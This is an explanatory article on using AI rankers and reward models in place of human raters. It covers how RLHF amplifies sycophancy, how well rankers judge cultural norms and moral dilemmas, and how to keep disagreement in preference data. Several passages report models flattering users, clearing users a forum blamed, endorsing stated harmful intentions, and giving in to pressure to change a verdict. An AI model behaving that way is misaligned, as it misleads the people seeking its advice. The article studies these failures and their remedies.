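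A slight preference can still have a large effect. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective changes the odds between two answers according to

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that takes the host's side to an equally good one that doesn't. The fitted reward is then higher for the first answer by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of taking the host's side by 58, so a policy that initially gives each answer half the time ends up taking the host's side 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses this kind of optimisation pressure, both in training and in best-of-N selection.

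In practice, preference training may be a smaller cause than this calculation suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three openly documented models. These are their averages for ELEPHANT's measures of comforting, hedging and accepted framing:

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
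|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all the increase in sycophancy came from imitating example answers. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Preference training may have added little because the preferences in these projects favored sycophancy only slightly, or because training stopped well short of the mathematical optimum. Human taste could also have entered earlier, because developers often fine-tune on answers from older chat models that had already gone through preference training. Whatever the reason, replacing the human rater with a ranker in the preference stage won't undo what the model learned from the example answers.

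### Whether a ranker corrects the taste for agreement

People are poor judges of sycophancy when they are the ones asking for advice. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from the same year in which sycophantic advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship. The participants still trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them more highly. A prompt that asks which answer is better for the user gives a ranker much the same task, with only the user's account of events. The ranker has no stake in the quarrel, which ought to help, but the Google DeepMind experiment with arguments about moral dilemmas gives little reason for optimism. Training on the model's own rankings left it siding with the person telling the story almost as often as before.

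*Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for people's well-being, argues that labels rewarding affirmation teach a model to confuse emotional support with endorsement. One remedy is to reward different qualities separately. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure, consistency and factual correctness. This cut one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points, but the method is easiest to apply where an answer can be right or wrong.

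Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead changed the question the ranker answers. For each conflict, a frozen copy of the model lists the other people the advice would affect and picks the most relevant. The policy writes several answers, some from those people's points of view, so that the set includes criticism of the user. The frozen copy labels each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays the user and each affected person, and decides whether that person would veto the answer. An answer that nobody vetoes is preferred to one that somebody vetoes, and the policy trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

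| Measure | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears users whom the forum blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both sides when each tells the story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Gap from people's endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |

The last row is the best evidence that the policy did more than learn to blame everyone, because its target is the rate at which people endorse users, not zero. The measure in the second row is also useful because it requires only two accounts of the same quarrel, with no judgement about who was right. The model produced the labels itself, without human raters or a stronger model. The same kind of ranker can therefore reproduce or reduce the preference for agreement, depending on whether the prompt asks it to consider anyone besides the user.

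However, a simulated stakeholder can draw only on what the model has learned. If an Iranian host takes away a dish after a guest politely refuses it once, and then asks whether that was rude, the method would have the model speak for the guest. A model that hasn't learned about taarof, the Iranian etiquette in which a guest may refuse food only out of politeness, would probably have the guest accept an answer that the host wasn't rude, because the guest did say no.

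## Testing the ranker against human judgement

A developer can test how well a ranker judges taarof by comparing its verdicts with those of Iranians on the same answers. Research groups have published several such comparisons since 2025. They suggest that rankers agree closely with people when the prompt states the relevant norm, and much less closely when it doesn't. The difference is probably real, but some of it comes from how the researchers measured agreement.

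### Setting up the comparison

If the prompt states a norm, any careful reader can check whether an answer follows it. Otherwise, the raters need to know the custom themselves. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in long answers, recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country in question. Most came through universities and an online platform, so the results may reflect what younger, well-educated people notice.

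Raters should have the same information as the ranker, but they shouldn't see its verdicts. In JuICE, native speakers working on their own marked an average of 2.3 errors per answer. They then reviewed errors that two language models had proposed, and the final collection has 7.1 errors per answer. Either people had overlooked many errors, or they accepted some that they wouldn't have marked if the models hadn't suggested them.

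A plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of JuICE's sentences correctly while finding only 24% of the faulty ones, because most sentences contain no error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if both sides kept their overall rates but labelled at random. In one test in *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), people and a ranker agreed on 85.7% of labels. People labelled 59.0% of the answers as following the norm, and the ranker labelled 48.6% that way. Chance agreement is therefore $0.590 \times 0.486 + 0.410 \times 0.514$, or about 0.50, and kappa is 0.72. For graded scores, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

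A ranker's kappa with human raters should be compared with the raters' kappa with one another, not with 1. Suppose half of all answers are acceptable and each rater is independently right 85% of the time. Two raters then agree on 74.5% of answers, which gives a kappa of 0.49. A ranker that never made a mistake would agree with each rater 85% of the time, for a kappa of 0.70. A ranker can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another by making fewer mistakes. It can also do so by making the same mistakes they do, and kappa doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

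Using several raters per item makes the standard more accurate. If each rater is right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%, so using more than three adds little when a correct answer exists. At 85% agreement, the margin of error falls from about 7 percentage points with 100 items to 3.5 with 400. Having three people judge 400 answers in each of 20 cultures would take 24,000 judgements, compared with the million needed to label the training data by hand.

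### When the prompt contains the norm

Arif and colleagues used norms in the Cultural Atlas to build CultureLens, a set of 9,261 situations from 75 countries. Three small models gave advice on each situation. Two rankers, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, then received the documented norm in their prompt and labelled the advice as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with it. Three people labelled 65 of the answers using the same information, without knowing which model had written each answer or how the rankers had labelled it.

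When judging whether an answer was fully aligned, the Gemma ranker had a kappa of 0.72 with people and the Qwen ranker had 0.73. On the 20 answers that all three people labelled, each ranker had a kappa of 0.80 with the majority label. The rankers were stricter than people in about 86% of the disagreements, and when a ranker called an answer aligned, people agreed 96% of the time. CRISP's evaluator, which was also given the norm, agreed with people about as well.

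The agreement is good, but the test was small. With 105 human labels, Gemma's true kappa could plausibly be from about 0.58 to 0.85. The two rankers agreed with each other more than with people (their kappa was 0.88 over all the answers), so a second ranker is a poor substitute for a person. Like CRISP's check, the test doesn't show whether the norms themselves are right.

### When the ranker has to supply the norm

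JuICE covers stories, creative ideas and practical advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and language models marked faulty passages in 1,050 answers, and the researchers kept a passage only if every human reviewer agreed it was wrong. This left 7,470 errors. The researchers then tested whether other models could find these errors without a list of norms.

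The best ranker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. Its F1 score, which combines these two shares, was 0.51, and GPT-5.5's was 0.50. Earlier Gemini and GPT models had proposed many of the errors, so the researchers also scored the rankers on only the errors that people had found themselves. No ranker found more than 48% of these.

Rankers mostly found thin errors, which someone could check against facts or grammar. They more often missed thick errors, which involve connotation, fit or missing context. For example, one Indonesian story presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The table gives the range among the six best rankers.

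| Error | Kind | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious language mistake | Thin | 36–72% |
| False fact about a culture | Thin | 38–69% |
| Cultural concept drawn too broadly or narrowly | Thick | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation | Thick | 25–55% |
| Essential context missing | Thick | 19–31% |

The last row would include the answer that tells an Iranian host to accept the first refusal. That answer contains no false statement, but it leaves out taarof.

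When its prompt explained the error categories and gave examples, Gemma-4-31B found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but it also raised more false alarms, so its F1 barely changed. When the prompt gave only examples of thin errors, the model missed more errors in four of the five thick categories. Ranking prompts that use worked examples should therefore include some where the error is an omission or a wrong association.

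The F1 of 0.51 and the kappa of 0.72 are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks. Finding every fault in a long text is harder than putting one label on an answer, and a ranker could choose the better of two answers without finding every error in the worse one. Judging by the native speakers' own counts, a person working alone would probably also score well below 1 at finding the faults.

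The second test without a known norm in the prompt concerns the Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a linguist and native Igbo speaker scored models' explanations of Igbo customs and proverbs from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 of the same answers, all written by other models.

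| Criterion | Requirement for 2 points | Weighted kappa | Linguist's average | Gemini's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Quality | Fluent and grammatical | 0.83 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic Proficiency | Fully appropriate to the context | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Epistemic Fidelity | Completely accurate and specific to the culture | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational Richness | Rich, nuanced and grounded in the culture | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

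The two lowest kappas amount to a single result, because the linguist gave every answer the same score for Epistemic Fidelity as for Representational Richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer can't be rich if its premise is false. Kappa is also hard to interpret when one rater's scores hardly vary. At least 94% of the linguist's scores for Epistemic Fidelity were 0, so a ranker that gave every answer a 0 would have matched nearly all of them and still had a kappa of 0. But Gemini's average score was about ten times the linguist's, which suggests it often gave credit for invented customs.

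Training pairs depend only on the order of the scores, so a ranker that scores every answer too high could still be useful. On Pragmatic Proficiency, the rank correlation between Gemini and the linguist was 0.88 despite the low kappa. But this may reflect little more than both raters' ability to recognise broken Igbo, because for all seven models the linguist's average on this criterion was about half the average for Linguistic Quality. On Epistemic Fidelity, the rank correlation was 0.28.

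Because the study used only one linguist, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from Gemini's errors and how much from that linguist's strictness. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also well behind current models, and it was weak on the subject. When it answered the same questions itself, it picked the right option 97% of the time, but only 26% of its written explanations were fully correct. Uzor and colleagues don't print the ranking prompt, so we can't tell whether Gemini had a reference answer. If it did, the low agreement would be evidence against the idea that a reference solves the problem.

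### How much the norm itself explains

These studies differ in their models, raters, tasks and statistics, as well as in whether the ranker was given the norm. A multiple-choice test in CultureLens provides a cleaner comparison. The same models chose between two actions, a task close to pairwise ranking, both with and without the norm.

| Model | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
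|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 93.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 98.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 98.3% | 44.0% |

Adding the true norm removed between 73% and 88% of the errors, which supports the hypothesis. Some of the gain may come from words shared by the norm and the correct option, since a language model wrote that option from the norm.

The last column shows the danger of relying on a written norm. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real custom, all three models did worse than guessing. The models retained their knowledge of the country. When Arif and colleagues blocked access to the words of the false norm in open-ended advice, Llama and Gemma gave the right advice in 86 to 89% of the cases they could answer from the country alone.

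The advice depended heavily on how the prompt introduced the false norm. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 8% of answers were correct. When the user expressed doubt about it, 43% of Llama's answers and 91% of Qwen's were correct. A developer could try adding a line that invites the ranker to question the norm, although Arif and colleagues tested models giving advice, not rankers. Training on false norms raised the share of correct answers to between 85 and 93% when the norm was false, but lowered it by 5 to 7 percentage points when the norm was true.

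Kappa can't reveal a false norm, because people who believe the same false norm will agree with the ranker. An answer that matches a norm can also still be wrong elsewhere. In JuICE, an answer about Korean desserts claimed that modern bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream. An automatic check passed the answer because it matched a documented norm that garlic bread in Korea is often sweet. Korean annotators marked the claim as unnatural because those desserts don't contain black garlic.

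### What weak reward models react to

Reward models also usually have to judge answers without being given the norm. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces CARB, a test of such models with 8,576 questions from ten cultures, each with its own language. The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. A reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Strong language models wrote the good answers using the correct cultural reference, and various models wrote the bad ones using references that didn't match.

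The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Safety was the easiest domain and values the hardest, and scores varied widely between cultures. The value questions came from the World Values Survey, so a good answer has to fit public opinion in a particular country. Facts and politeness are less useful for judging that.

CARB scores also predicted how well reward models worked in training. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy and then tested the policies on cultural questions. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many languages, explained less than 10%. A developer can therefore use a test like CARB to reject a poor reward model before paying for a training run. However, GPT-4o graded two of the three cultural tests, so the correlation may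 partly reflect preferences that GPT-4o shares with the reward models that scored well on CARB.

To find out what the scores responded to, the researchers edited 100 answers each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish in four ways:

- They changed the central cultural fact but kept the name of the culture.
- They removed the name of the culture.
- They translated the answer into another language.
- They rephrased it.

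Replacing the custom is the only edit that makes a good answer wrong, so it should change the score most. It did for the best reward models, but the weaker ones' scores changed more when the researchers removed a label or altered the wording. A weaker model might give a high score to an answer that mentions taarof by name and then tells the host to clear the table at the first refusal. A developer can run the same check with a few dozen edited answers, and people only need to confirm that each edit made the intended change.

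### Writing the criteria before the verdict

The same researchers propose a remedy called Think-as-Locals. It trains a reward model that works in words, first writing down what people in the culture would look for and then choosing between two answers. Training uses two rewards. One is +1 for the correct verdict and −1 for the wrong one. The other measures whether the written criteria made the correct verdict more likely:

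$$R_{\text{appr}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|j|}\Big[\log p(j_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, z) - \log p(j_t \mid x, y_1, y_2)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the text with the criteria, $j$ is the correct verdict and $|j|$ is its length in tokens. Suppose the correct verdict is a single token that picks the insisting answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.55 before writing any criteria. If the model then writes that Iranian hosts should repeat an offer and the probability rises to 0.85, the criteria score $\log(0.85/0.55)$, or 0.44. If it instead writes that a good host respects a guest's first answer and the probability falls to 0.30, they score −0.61.

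| Base model | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |

These scores cover Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The gains on CARB are large, but most of them probably come from the training data. When the researchers retrained RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, under comparable conditions, it scored 75.5, only 3.3 points below Think-as-Locals.

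The trained models reacted more to changes in the custom and less to changes in labels and wording, which is stronger evidence that the method works as intended. But the second reward is higher for any text that leads the model to the recorded verdict, so a criterion such as "mentions a local dish" would score well if local dishes happened to appear in the better answers. Local people should therefore check the verdicts and also read a sample of the criteria.

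### Comparing moral judgements

In ethics too, rankers agree with people more reliably on what an answer recommends than on what it should recommend. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models scenarios in which a government restricts a human right, sometimes during an emergency. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each written response endorsed the restriction, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people also rated 100 of the responses. They gave the same score on 56% of them (kappa 0.43) and were within a point of each other on 95%. GPT-4.1 was two or more points away from either person on only four responses.

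Samway and colleagues also asked four people for their own views on 20 scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the people when answering with a number, but nine did when writing a paragraph, and most of those nine were more willing to accept the restriction than the people were. With so few scenarios, the lack of a significant difference in the numerical answers is weak evidence of agreement. But many ranking prompts ask for a written explanation before the verdict, so a test that uses bare numbers may not predict their results.

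Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models match people do not hold up.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* is more favourable and describes chatbots as giving reasonable answers to moral quandaries. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to the New York Times columnist's. Popularity is a doubtful measure of the quality of advice, though, since people also tend to like advice that takes their side.

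Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best current models probably reason better about morality than the median person. If so, a low kappa between the ranker and crowdworkers might reflect poor judgement by the crowdworkers rather than the ranker. The essay mainly supports its claim by inviting readers to try the models on hard cases, which is reasonable but doesn't replace a blind comparison. General ability isn't a safe guide either, since in *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) models' results on mathematics, code and science didn't predict how well they reasoned about moral problems.

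*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and others, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter). Agreement with human labels measures only performance. A model's training data may include the standard dilemmas and discussions of them, so it can match people on those and still fail on a new case.

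The roadmap calls for unfamiliar cases and for controlled changes to them, only some of which should alter the verdict. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party. For the dinner question, a developer could add that the guest's doctor has forbidden rice, which should make the ranker prefer the answer that stops offering. Moving the dinner from Monday to Tuesday should change nothing. CARB's edits work the same way. These checks need fewer human labels than a full comparison because the developer knows in advance which verdicts should change.

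Such tests are harder to write when people disagree about which considerations matter. Haas and colleagues call for evaluations specific to each culture, perhaps through a global initiative. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be. A developer may not need to settle whether a ranker is morally competent to use it on familiar cases, but the answer affects how well a good score on those cases predicts its performance on others.

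### Unstable models and unstable people

All of these comparisons assume that the ranker and the people each have a judgement to compare. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenge this assumption for models. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

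The researchers found similar effects in a task closer to ranking. The models rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching from comparing two letters to scoring each one alone significantly changed the models' apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking for a reason before the rating also changed it on three dimensions, by larger amounts. A kappa measured with a pairwise prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will agree with people when it scores each answer alone.

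Asking a model to answer as someone from a given country didn't solve the problem. With an optimised prompt, the models' answers were still almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models gave nearly the same answers for every country, close to the middle of each scale. Such a model will seem well aligned with any country whose people also answer near the middle.

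Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run cultural tests commit to their methods in advance and look for conditions under which a result fails. They don't conclude that the tests are worthless. The objection is strongest against claims that a model "has" the values of some country. A developer who needs a ranker for one purpose can use a narrower test, with the same prompt, scale and answer order as in the training pipeline, and then check whether changes that shouldn't matter affect the result.

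People's preferences can also be weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 annotators to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer labelled as the chosen one. Annotators did not object in 91% of these cases. One annotator had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, even though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

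This result weakens the case for using written explanations to confirm that a label is sound, but it doesn't mean that the original choices were random. Someone can have a sensible reason for choosing an answer and still forget a minute later which one they chose. The texts were also unfamiliar and mattered little to the participants personally. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. An Iranian might notice a swap more readily if the page claimed that they had told a host to stop offering after one refusal.

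When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected, nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the mistake in 4 to 33% of cases. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, they usually did, at a median rate of 91% across thirteen models. A developer who challenges a verdict will therefore learn more about the model's compliance than about the answers. It is safer to ask again in a new conversation.

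Bad labels can also go unnoticed after training. Wu swapped the labels on a random 10% of preference pairs, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank faster. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap for a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. Swapping the 30% of pairs hardest to separate nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the easiest 30% left most of it. A few careless labels on obvious cases may therefore do little harm, but close calls need more careful labelling.

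The simplest way to check human raters is to show them some of the same pairs again a week later, in the opposite order. If each rater repeats their choice 82% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, each choice matches the rater's settled view about 90% of the time. Even a ranker that always matched that view would disagree with about one in ten of the rater's choices.

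## Questions on which people disagree

Asking raters the same question twice exposes careless choices, but on some questions people disagree even when they choose carefully. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) presents 1,730 dilemmas in which two widely held values conflict. In one, a woman discovers that her brother has been cheating on his wife. She can put honesty first and urge him to confess to his wife, or put loyalty first and keep the secret to protect him. If she asks a chat model what to do, its developer has already influenced the answer through the training data. The usual training method can produce a model that strongly favours one side even when the public is divided, and using a ranker makes this more likely.

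### How training loses a split

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that recommends urging a confession, and 40 prefer the one that recommends secrecy. If the developer keeps all 100 choices, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first answer a lead in score of $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. If a ranker instead labels the pair 100 times and picks the majority's answer every time, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the lead. This loss falls from 0.51 at a lead of 0.41 to 0.05 at a lead of 3, and it keeps falling as the lead grows, without reaching a minimum.

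A reward model trained this way describes the raters badly. Averaged over the 100 people, a lead of 3 gives a loss of 1.25, compared with 0.67 for the correct lead and 0.69 for giving each answer a 50% chance. Measuring accuracy won't reveal the problem, because a ranker that always picks confession agrees with 60% of the raters, while one that matches the vote by picking confession 60% of the time agrees with them only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). So a developer who selects rankers by how often they agree with individual people will tend to select one that always picks the majority's answer and doesn't show that people disagree.

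Pooling the raters loses information too, even when people supply every label. Suppose 400 raters put honesty first and 90% of them prefer confession, while another 400 put loyalty first and only 10% of them prefer it. The combined vote is tied, even though within each group the favoured answer leads by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in log-odds.

With 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, the combined vote is 480 to 320, which is again 60/40. A modest lead of 0.41 can therefore come from two groups with firm and opposite views. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, warn that a model trained on average preferences "may be well-aligned to no one in particular". They add that developers often treat low agreement as noise and filter out those examples, which removes the cases where people hold different values.

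Even a reward model with exactly the right lead doesn't guarantee a balanced policy. If the policy starts out recommending each course half the time, training it to the optimum with $\beta = 1$ makes it recommend confession 60% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point and exaggerates the majority, just as it exaggerated the slight taste for flattery.

### An experiment on questions without consensus

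A ranker would do less damage if it declared a tie whenever people disagree. Radharapu and colleagues, at Meta, tested whether models do this. They collected 905 questions with two defensible answers each from ten datasets. The subjects include moral dilemmas, social norms, politics, personal taste and unsolved problems in science. Where a dataset recorded people's votes, the researchers kept the questions on which people were split. In MoCa, for instance, 25 people had answered each moral dilemma, and the researchers kept the 43 on which no answer won more than 70% of the vote.

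They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model took four roles:

- As an *answerer*, it reasoned about the question and chose one side, the other side or a neutral option such as "both".
- As a *pairwise ranker*, it read a short argument for each side and picked the better one or declared a tie. Another copy of the same model had written the arguments.
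- As a *pointwise ranker*, it scored each argument alone, and two equal scores counted as neutral.
- As a *debate ranker*, it read three rounds of debate between two copies of itself and chose a winner or a tie.

Neutrality is the share of neutral verdicts in each role. These are the averages of the five models on the moral and cultural questions:

| Questions | Answerer | Pairwise ranker | Pointwise ranker | Debate ranker |
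|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCa (moral dilemmas) | 65% | 12% | 35% | 22% |
| Scruples (personal conflicts) | 64% | 13% | 46% | 23% |
| Social Chemistry 101 (social rules) | 68% | 4% | 42% | 39% |
| NormAd (national etiquette) | 68% | 6% | 43% | 50% |

On all ten datasets, every model was less neutral when ranking pairs of answers than when answering questions itself. The two Llama models never declared a tie on the etiquette questions or the social rules. Asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o gave three arguments for each side and called the decision personal. When ranking answers to that question, it sided with vegetarianism, citing health and the environment.

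The other two ranking roles had exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave equal scores to 83% of the etiquette pairs as a pointwise ranker but was neutral on only 55% of those questions as an answerer. It was also more neutral as a pointwise ranker on the other three datasets in the table. The smaller Llama model was more neutral after a debate than as an answerer on Scruples and NormAd. On MoCa's dilemmas, GPT-4o declared ties slightly more often in pairwise ranking (39%) than it gave equal scores in pointwise ranking (34%).

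A ranker can pick an argument without agreeing with its position. The ranking prompt was about helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and in the transcripts Radharapu and colleagues saw rankers attend more to reasoning and presentation than to the position. If rankers choose by the writing, each side should win some of the time and the policy mostly learns a style, whereas choosing by position teaches it an opinion. The neutrality measure can't distinguish these cases. The researchers' examples suggest that position plays some part, since rankers often used utilitarian reasoning on moral dilemmas and preferred to save the larger number. Pointwise neutrality may be too high, because most arguments scored well and the average gap was only about one point, so a ranker with a slight preference would often give equal scores on a ten-point scale.

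How often the answerers stayed neutral also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o stayed neutral on 73% of the Scruples questions and 84% of MoCa's dilemmas when given a neutral option, but on only 21% and 30% when it wrote freely without one. Few users offer a chat model a neutral option, so in ordinary use GPT-4o probably took sides on most such dilemmas. On MoCa, it was even less neutral when writing freely than when ranking pairs. There is stronger evidence that writing freely made it more neutral on social rules, where it was neutral on 49% of questions when writing freely and 2% when ranking pairs.

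Some of the questions aren't contested. One NormAd item tests whether the model agrees that people should use either the right hand or both hands when they exchange gifts, but it doesn't name a country. A neutral answer is sensible without that information, though most informed people would agree on an answer once they knew the country.

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest newer evidence is about fact-checking. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models 150 claims for which a dataset lists both supporting and refuting evidence. The prompt described the verdict "conflicting" in detail, gave three examples of it and told the models not to pick a side in such cases. They still did so on 21 to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of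 the models correctly said that it was for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. They could also answer "hard to say". Models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 chose that option more often on questions that had split the annotators. This result is encouraging because it suggests that current models respond to disagreement when they describe a text, but describing a judge's philosophy is a different task from deciding whose philosophy is better.

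A model's written answers may also reveal which side it favors, even when they seem neutral. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that the stance in models' free-text answers to dilemmas closely tracks their forced choices, with a median correlation of 0.87. A balanced tone is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preference that could affect its rankings.

### Remedies tried on the brother's secret

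The easiest remedy is to record a tie whenever people divide. Training then brings the rewards for confession and secrecy closer together, which avoids teaching certainty. But a tie treats a 60/40 vote like an even one and leaves out any information about the two camps. It also doesn't make the model neutral, because equal rewards leave the policy's starting odds unchanged. The models that Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh tested chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time when their choice didn't depend on how the prompt was worded. A policy that starts out recommending confession that often would still do so after training on any number of ties.

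A label can instead keep the distribution of views. For a 60/40 vote the loss becomes

$$L = -0.6\log\sigma(g) - 0.4\log\sigma(-g)$$

which is smallest at the correct lead of 0.41. This preserves the size of the majority, and a developer can apply it to any pair for which vote shares exist. The starting odds remain a problem, though. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that began at 93% would move to 95%, further from the public's 60%. And if training did reproduce the public's split, the model would tell six women in ten to urge a confession and four to keep quiet, at random. That is a fair sample of opinion, but no single woman would get better advice from it.

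A developer can't find out what share of people prefer each answer by asking one ranker ten times, because that only measures how much the ranker's verdicts vary. Radharapu and colleagues compared rankers' verdicts with human votes and found that pairwise rankers were further from the human split than pointwise ones. Voting among several models doesn't necessarily help, because a majority vote reinforces any bias the models share, as Xu points out. Asking a model to estimate the human vote directly is more promising, but the developer would need real votes to check the estimates.

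Raters can also label the pair by recording the qualities of each answer, without an overall verdict. In a small test in *JudgeProfile* (2026) on everyday topics such as choosing a stand mixer, people and models reached the same majority verdict on individual attributes in 54 of 55 comparisons, but on the better answer overall in only 13 of 22. If this pattern extends to dilemmas, raters would mostly agree that one answer is more honest and the other more loyal, but disagree about which quality should count for more. The attribute labels would then be reliable, and how to weigh the attributes would remain a separate, visible decision.

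A separate reward model for each group goes further, because it keeps opposite views from cancelling out. Take the 500 raters who put honesty first and the 300 who put loyalty first, and add a third answer that explains what the woman owes to each person. Suppose the two reward models give these scores, with each group's least favourite answer set to zero:

| Answer | Honesty group | Loyalty group | Average over all 800 people | Lower of the two scores |
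|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge him to confess | 2.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Keep the secret | 0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Set out both duties | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A developer who maximises the average should train the model to recommend confession, the larger group's favourite. A developer who wants to avoid any answer that either group strongly dislikes should choose the third. This second rule protects minorities, but it depends on comparing scores across groups, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives no basis for that because it determines only the differences within a group. Adding two points to all the loyalty group's scores would not change how well that reward model fits its raters, but the lower scores in the last column would become 2, 0 and 1.2, and the second rule would then favour confession. Setting each group's least favourite answer to zero is a reasonable convention, but it is a moral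 choice, even though it looks technical.

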